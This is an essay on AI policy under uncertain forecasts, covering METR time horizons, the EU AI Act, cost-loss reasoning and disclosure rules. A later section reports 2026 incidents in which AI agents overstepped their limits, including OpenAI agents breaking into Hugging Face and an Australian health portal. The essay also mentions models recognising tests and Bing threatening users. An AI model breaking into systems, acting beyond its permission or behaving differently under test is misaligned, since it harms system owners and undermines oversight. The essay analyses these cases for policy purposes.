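Many of today's decision-makers will also still be in their jobs when the predicted harms are due. A US senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. But this may give politicians less reason to act than it seems to. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on disaster preparedness, even though nearly half of the savings came within four years.

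People can also check forecasts about AI much sooner than forecasts about climate. Hausfather and colleagues thought ten years of temperature data was too little to judge the IPCC's 2007 projection. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of AI's year-end time horizon looked too low by February.

Quick feedback lets forecasters correct themselves. In mid-August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027*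 scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Forecasters should revise their estimates this quickly when the evidence changes as quickly. But a minister who had planned around the August date would have lost about a year of preparation time in under three months.

### Learning which forecasters to trust

It takes a lot of feedback to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a series of unrelated events, another gives 50%, and the first is right. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in the first forecaster's favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If seven of the first ten events happen, the odds are:

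1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3 to 1

That is too weak to settle an argument. Reaching about 19 to 1 would take 36 events. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved 38 questions after three years, but only four measured AI's abilities, and those four results were closely linked.

Companies also keep some of the best evidence private. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR still published its main conclusions and disclosed which ones relied on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and the forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 relied on an estimate that few outsiders can check.

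### How far AI moves during one Congress

A US Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues:

- 24 months ÷ 3.6 months ≈ 6.7 doublings
- 2 multiplied by itself 6.7 times ≈ 100

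The time horizon would therefore grow about 100-fold during one Congress. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, and 100 times that is 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work. The world's yearly CO2 emissions rose by 21% between 1997, when governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, and 2005, when it came into force. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by that much in a month.

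The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) had put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give 11-fold growth in two years. The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. When METR revised its test in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

A hundredfold rise in AI's time horizon does not mean a hundredfold rise in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's models are well past 30 minutes, so this finding affects comparisons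 with earlier years more than the forecast for the next two years.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In June, he thought policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

Waiting seemed sensible in 2023 and 2024 because Anthropic could not tell what form the dangers would take. A law written then might have required useless paperwork and missed the real threats, so the company asked only for transparency rules. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer light rules at first, but the dangers were also hard to define. Legislators have to act after a danger is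 clear enough to define and before it is too late to control. That window lasted more than a decade for ozone, but for AI it may last only about two years, the length of one Congress.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union began work on its AI Act early. The table shows the Act's path, based mostly on European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step |
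|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act |
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI begin to apply |
| April and August 2025 | The standards bodies miss two deadlines |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply, without fines for the developers |
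| May 2026 | The Parliament and member states postpone the high-risk rules |
| August 2026 | Most other rules begin to apply |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are due to apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover are due to apply (originally August 2027) |

Writing the EU's AI Act and putting it into effect will have taken more than seven years. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, so legislators had to add one during negotiations. The rules for high-risk uses were then postponed by another 16 months. At METR's rate, AI's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it can complete, grows about 22-fold in 16 months.

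Missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official standard counts as complying with the corresponding part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires. The first standard appeared in October 2026, three and a half years after the Commission asked for the standards.

The delay left the substance of the rules largely unchanged. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties on risk management and human oversight stay the same, and that rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI took effect on time. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only gave itself more time.

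Seven years is not unusual for a large EU law. The EU's data protection regulation took more than six years to go from proposal to application, so the AI Act's pace is weak evidence that officials took AI less seriously than other subjects. The delay also matters less than the 22-fold figure suggests for some harms, such as those from unfair hiring software, which spreads only as fast as employers buy it.

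### The case that AI's effects will come slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advances in AI's abilities are a poor guide to how soon it will change society. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and persuading people to use them, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A company can release a better model within months, but a hospital then has to choose a product, test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

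Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories and how people worked in them.

Caution slows adoption too, especially where mistakes are costly. For example, the hospital software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital.

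Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They claim that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and they find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In slides summarising the argument, Narayanan gives policymakers two tasks, "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where resilience means the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turned out to be normal, because limiting it to a few companies would concentrate power.

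If they are right, legislators have much more time than METR's doubling rate implies. Harms would appear gradually, and governments could correct their mistakes along the way.

By November 2026 the argument gave more weight to AI's progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of change, but they criticise those who treat existing institutions as fixed. If slow clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they say researchers should ask whether trials could be faster, not just cite them as proof that AI will change little.

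### Evidence on diffusion

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR reported a similar result in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can automatically reward correct ones.

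AI may perform much worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google released on how well the same models handle tasks from the companies' own staff. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting benchmark scores into task lengths.

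If horizons for real work were growing as fast as those METR measures, a 33-fold gap between the two would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied, so the gap was widening.

Jobs data mostly show slow change. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. The clinic also has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton advised people to stop training them. Todd found no visible effect of AI on total employment. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

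AI companies are the clearest case of fast adoption. Amodei points out that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at major AI companies. Customers' slowness to buy AI doesn't hold back this use, which could speed up the next round of models. But even these companies face bottlenecks. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, far less than one might expect if writing code were the main constraint.

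The slow spread of AI is therefore a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals, offices and the economy. It is a weaker reason to expect little danger from AI that developers use in their own laboratories or that a small group uses to attack others. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to regulate it.

### Are governments discounting AI warnings?

Ordinary people have not dismissed the warnings. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Climate change divides the parties much more sharply. But the worry about AI may not be strong, since at the end of 2025 fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem.

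Governments initially responded quickly. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU met for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Later meetings moved away from that subject and dropped "safety" from their names. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026.

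American federal policy has changed direction more than once. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025 and in December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a greater government role. The White House later backed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

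While the federal government hesitated, California passed SB 53 in 2025, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois passed similar bills. These laws resemble the 1992 climate convention, which required countries to report their emissions but not to cut them. They make it easier to see what companies are doing, but they don't limit what companies build or how fast they build it.

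Measured in years, governments have still moved faster on AI than they did on climate change. The first binding emissions targets took effect seventeen years after Hansen's 1988 testimony. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply less than two years after the Bletchley summit.

The strongest recent pressure to pace AI has come from inside the industry. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on the July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up, and in November he proposed federal legislation.

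Few others have taken up Amodei's plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that the industry should not police itself. He notes that when Amodei made the September proposal, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public.

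In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. One objection is in the headline of a 2026 article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

This record looks more like climate policy after 1990 than before it. Some officials doubt the warnings, as Sacks does, but many people accept that there is a danger and haven't agreed on who should bear the burden of reducing it. Companies fear losing ground to rivals, and the US government fears losing ground to China. The US Senate similarly refused to cut emissions unless developing countries did too.

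That is not enough to show that governments are giving catastrophe less weight than the evidence supports, because nobody knows how much weight it deserves. The argument is stronger for hacking. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest group gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating that year, and it did. But Trump's order came only in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI was at finding security flaws. Amodei says most policymakers were hard to persuade while the danger was still a forecast, and many became more open to acting once they could see it.

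### Did the 2026 incidents change policy?

AI's closest equivalent to the first visible signs of global warming came in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly did things their developers did not intend. The best known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

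These signals are easier to notice than early global warming was, because people can recognize a break-in without decades of records to rule out natural variation. But they are harder to interpret, because the direct harm was small and people disagree about whether the incidents reveal a deep problem with controlling AI or ordinary carelessness about security. The public also relies heavily on the companies to disclose them.

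The break-in drew attention to other warnings. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the July statement to the OpenAI break-in in a caption, though the statement doesn't mention it and is mainly about the automation of AI research. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

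None of these steps is a new law. California is using powers it already had, Anthropic invited the evaluators who work inside the company, and the EU has kept its postponed dates.

The incidents could still affect legislation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and negotiations were already under way when the report appeared. If governments took as long after the Hugging Face break-in, they would reach an agreement in November 2028. By then, the time horizon would have grown more than 200-fold at METR's current rate.

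## How should a policymaker act on forecasts of uncertain reliability?

Officials will have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows which forecasters to trust. In some decisions the same choice is right across a wide range of probabilities, while in others a small change in the forecast changes which choice is right. A simple rule from weather forecasting helps to tell these decisions apart.

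### The cost-loss rule

Under the *cost-loss rule*, people should pay for protection when:

probability × avoidable loss > cost

The 20% threshold for salting roads in the cry-wolf experiment is an example, since salting cost a fifth of the loss it prevented.

Suppose AI might cause a $1 trillion disaster, and a $10 billion measure would halve the loss. The measure would save $500 billion if the disaster happened, so it is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 2%. One adviser puts the chance at 3%, which makes the expected saving $15 billion, so the government should act. A second adviser says 0.4%, which makes the expected saving only $2 billion, so the government should wait. Such a wide disagreement is realistic, since AI experts and superforecasters differed by about as much over the risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

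Suppose the official remembers how often people have oversold AI and halves the first adviser's figure to 1.5%. The expected saving falls to $7.5 billion, and the measure is no longer worth its price. If the adviser had said 20%, halving it would not have changed the decision. An official should work out the break-even probability before arguing about the forecast, because a better forecast is useful only if it could move the estimate from one side of that probability to the other.

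The break-even probability also depends on how well the measure works. If it prevented only a tenth of the loss, the break-even would rise to 10% and neither adviser would support it. People argue mostly about the chance of disaster, but estimates of how much a given measure would prevent are at least as scarce as estimates of that chance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the lack of evidence on how well measures work among the main gaps.

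### The value of waiting

The rule compares only acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait and learn more. Suppose two years of research would show for certain whether the disaster is coming, and the measure would still work then. By waiting, the government would spend the $10 billion only if the disaster was coming, in which case it would come out $490 billion ahead. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

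| Estimated chance of disaster | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting for a certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 1.5% | −$2.5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 0.4% | −$8 billion | $2 billion |

Waiting looks better in every row, but the last column assumes that the disaster can't strike during the two years. For the first adviser, acting now is better if a disaster that is coming has more than about a two-thirds chance of striking before the answer arrives.

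Research also rarely gives a certain answer. If the official knew no more after two years than before, waiting would have gained nothing and left people unprotected. Much the same happened with climate change, where scientists took four decades to substantially narrow the estimated range of warming from doubled CO2. Option value is therefore a good reason to wait only if someone is collecting the information in the meantime.

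### Harms that are irreversible or beyond price

When a decision can't be undone, people can't correct it as they learn more. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once they have published its files, and users can strip out its safeguards, whereas a developer who holds the model back can still publish it later. This is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before releasing a model than evidence of danger before delaying it. But delay deprives researchers and poorer countries of the model in the meantime, and it achieves little if a rival publishes a similar one.

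The rule also fails when the loss is too large to price. If each of the world's eight billion lives counts for just $1 million, extinction is a loss of $8,000 trillion, and a $10 billion measure that halves the risk is worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is one in 400,000. No forecaster can distinguish that from one in 40 million. An official who followed the rule would have to fund protection against every catastrophe that anyone could describe, which is close to Nordhaus's objection about the asteroid. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to an extreme risk. For harms this large, it is more useful to debate whether a measure would work and what damage it might do.

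### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about the harm they do takes much longer to collect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Testing models before release does not solve the problem, because the results poorly predict what happens when people use them. Bengio's team describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. Companies also often don't tell outsiders what they know went wrong during development.

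### The California report

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three senior academics to help the state develop a better approach. Their group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts predictions as evidence along with observed harm, if the predictions rest on modelling, adversarial testing or comparison with past cases. It notes that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists had a tested theory of what a bomb would do, and no such theory connects an AI system's abilities to a catastrophe.

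The main historical cases include tobacco and fossil fuels. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. The tobacco companies' own research found the same link, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first US rules, in 1966, required only one line on each cigarette packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The oil industry's record resembles Exxon's. Researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned in 1968 of melting ice caps and rising seas, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risks.

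Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the risks of their products than the government did. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers disclose their safety practices and test results, that independent experts check them, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They add that AI companies may not share the tobacco and oil firms' motives.

Bommasani and colleagues use a chosen sample of cases, like Alexander's list of neglected dangers. It includes harms that governments tackled late and rules that worked, such as seat belt laws and building codes, but no rule that proved a mistake. The cases show that delay can do great harm, but not how often early action is wasted. That gap matters less for disclosure rules than for a ban, because unnecessary disclosure does less damage.

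California then passed SB 53. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as an attempt to carry out the recommendations, and as much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, wrote that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" only if the risks meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of its cause.

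Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models and reporting serious incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one.

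In the option-value table, even the adviser who puts the chance of disaster at 0.4% should pay up to about $2 billion for a certain answer. Disclosure is worth much less because it falls far short of certainty, but it may still be worth its cost to people who disagree about the danger.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They print three quotations without naming the sources: a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart. People ask for more evidence both when they are stalling and when the evidence is thin, so the resemblance is little help in telling which is happening with AI.

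The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. The seventeen apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, and Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify delaying substantive rules. They still disagree, mostly about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the harm from making the wrong company register a model practically negligible. That is probably true of filing one form, but they don't estimate what all 15 requirements would cost a small developer.

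### Measures that suit many forecasts

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for coordinating with other countries. Both advisers could support such spending if it were cheap enough.

Measures like these are easy to agree on partly because they require so little. In 1983 a US National Academy of Sciences committee recommended more climate research, which was also useful under any forecast. The government used the committee's findings to play down the danger. A government laboratory that finds a dangerous model can't stop its release unless a law gives someone that power. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of this preparation would come too late.

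### Rules triggered by measured capability

An *if-then commitment* ties a response to a test result. A developer might promise to add stronger security and monitor users in real time if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. In 2025 several developers applied extra safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had crossed such a threshold.

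Most of these commitments are voluntary and written by the companies themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standard outside audit exists and that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Companies can also change which risks they cover, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from the risks it rates. Writing the trigger into law would fix that, but the measurement could still fail, because models increasingly recognise tests and benchmarks become less useful over time. Some laws use the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for its abilities, but developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which these thresholds don't count.

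Sarma and colleagues also warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They prefer triggers that make officials reassess their plans. One example is an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own. In November 2026 METR put the longest time horizon at 27 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, although METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. A reassessment that began then might last a year, which is the kind of delay the trigger was meant to avoid. An automatic rule would avoid it but would sometimes respond to a faulty measurement.

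### Disclosure and incident reports

Regulators can use incident reports to learn about harms that tests missed. The usual examples to follow are the systems for reporting side effects of medicines and aviation accidents. Bommasani and colleagues think existing regulators could often act on such reports without new powers.

Companies have reasons to stay quiet about risks when they have no legal duty to report them. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice may know less about its own risks, because staff avoid writing them down. A duty to document risks would take away the option of leaving them unrecorded.

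Disclosure also helps only if someone can check it and act on it. American smokers had the Surgeon General's report on lung cancer from 1964, but the cautious one-line warning added to packets two years later did little to change their smoking. Incident reports have a further limit for AI, because they record only what has already gone wrong. They can show a rise in fraud or break-ins, but they would give no warning of a catastrophe with no smaller precedents.

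### Standing forecast panels

A government could pay a permanent panel to forecast AI's progress and effects, and publish its accuracy scores. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, show what such a panel could offer. They surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the US economy overall, then under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

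In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. The experts expected the economy to grow about 4% a year in that case, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half the drop.

The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. An official who funded only better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved. Karger and colleagues also asked how six policies would change growth and employment, and those estimates are more useful to a government than a probability alone. About 72% of economists supported retraining workers and 14% supported a job guarantee, while the public supported both.

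These conditional forecasts are hard to score, because nobody can check the rapid-scenario answers unless AI progress turns out to be rapid. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which chip makers adopted as a target. A warning that leads to effective action will look like a false alarm in the panel's published scores, unless the panel was asked what would happen if nobody acted.

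Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that officials can give more weight to forecasters with good records. These tournaments would improve short-range forecasts of AI's abilities, but the 2022 tournament suggested that they might do little for forecasts of catastrophe.

### Resilience

Officials can also prepare to absorb harm without knowing when it will come or who will cause it. Repairing the software in hospitals and power grids helps against human hackers, hostile governments and AI agents. The same reasoning supports *defence in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

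Suppose three safeguards each stop 80% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of attacks get past all three. If a shared flaw makes them fail on the same attacks, 20% get through. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a few models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could affect many systems at once. Safeguards built on the same model could also share a flaw, so three of them may be little better than one.

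Resilience also takes time to build, and it cannot help people recover from extinction. If AI removes many jobs quickly, governments will need larger unemployment and retraining schemes, which Sarma and colleagues estimate take years of legislative and administrative work. The research on disaster spending found that voters rarely reward such preparation.

### Could AI have its own IPCC?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the series, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the report makes no policy recommendations. A report like this can establish what experts agree on, which makes it harder for a minister to rely on one convenient dissenter. It can't create agreement, though, and experts' estimates of extinction risk differ so widely that an honest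 summary has to say so.

It also has trouble keeping up with AI, even though the AI report appears every year, while the IPCC has published its main assessments five to eight years apart. The February 2026 edition estimated that AI could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's estimate was six times as long, if "reliably" means four times in five. The same edition said that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't prove the judgement wrong, but a minister who had read it in February would have been poorly prepared for the break-in.

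Sarma and colleagues suggest following many indicators almost in real time, more like a trading firm than a scientific academy. This would be faster, but the IPCC gets much of its authority from slow rounds of review, which a monthly bulletin could not have. Even that authority has limits, and emissions have risen since the IPCC's first report.

### The case against acting early

A rule can address the wrong risk. If the EU had quickly passed the first draft of its AI Act, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, companies would have spent money complying with a law that missed what is now the main concern.

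Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Restrictions on open-weight models could leave a few large laboratories in control. Lawmakers can exempt small developers using thresholds that officials can revise, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, but a small developer can still build a dangerous model.

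Of a safety rule's downsides, lost benefits are the hardest to see. If the $10 billion measure also delayed $10 billion worth of useful products, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 4%, and even the first adviser would vote against it. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can count the innovations never pursued. If Waymo is right that its cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that kept them off the roads for an extra year would lead to injuries, and the injured would never know that the rule was responsible, just as people saved by a successful safety rule don't know that it saved them.

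Objections to acting on uncertain forecasts are strongest against bans, licences and limits on release, where mistakes do a lot of harm and are hard to reverse. They are much weaker against incident reporting. Lawmakers can limit the harm from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date, though the companies it covers would lobby to let it lapse.

Governments can also prepare a costly measure without committing to use it. In 1976, an adviser proposed doing this by stockpiling swine flu vaccine, but committee members feared that the response would then come too late. For AI, governments could draft emergency powers and train inspectors now, then decide later whether to use them. The faster AI improves, the stronger the objection about delay becomes.
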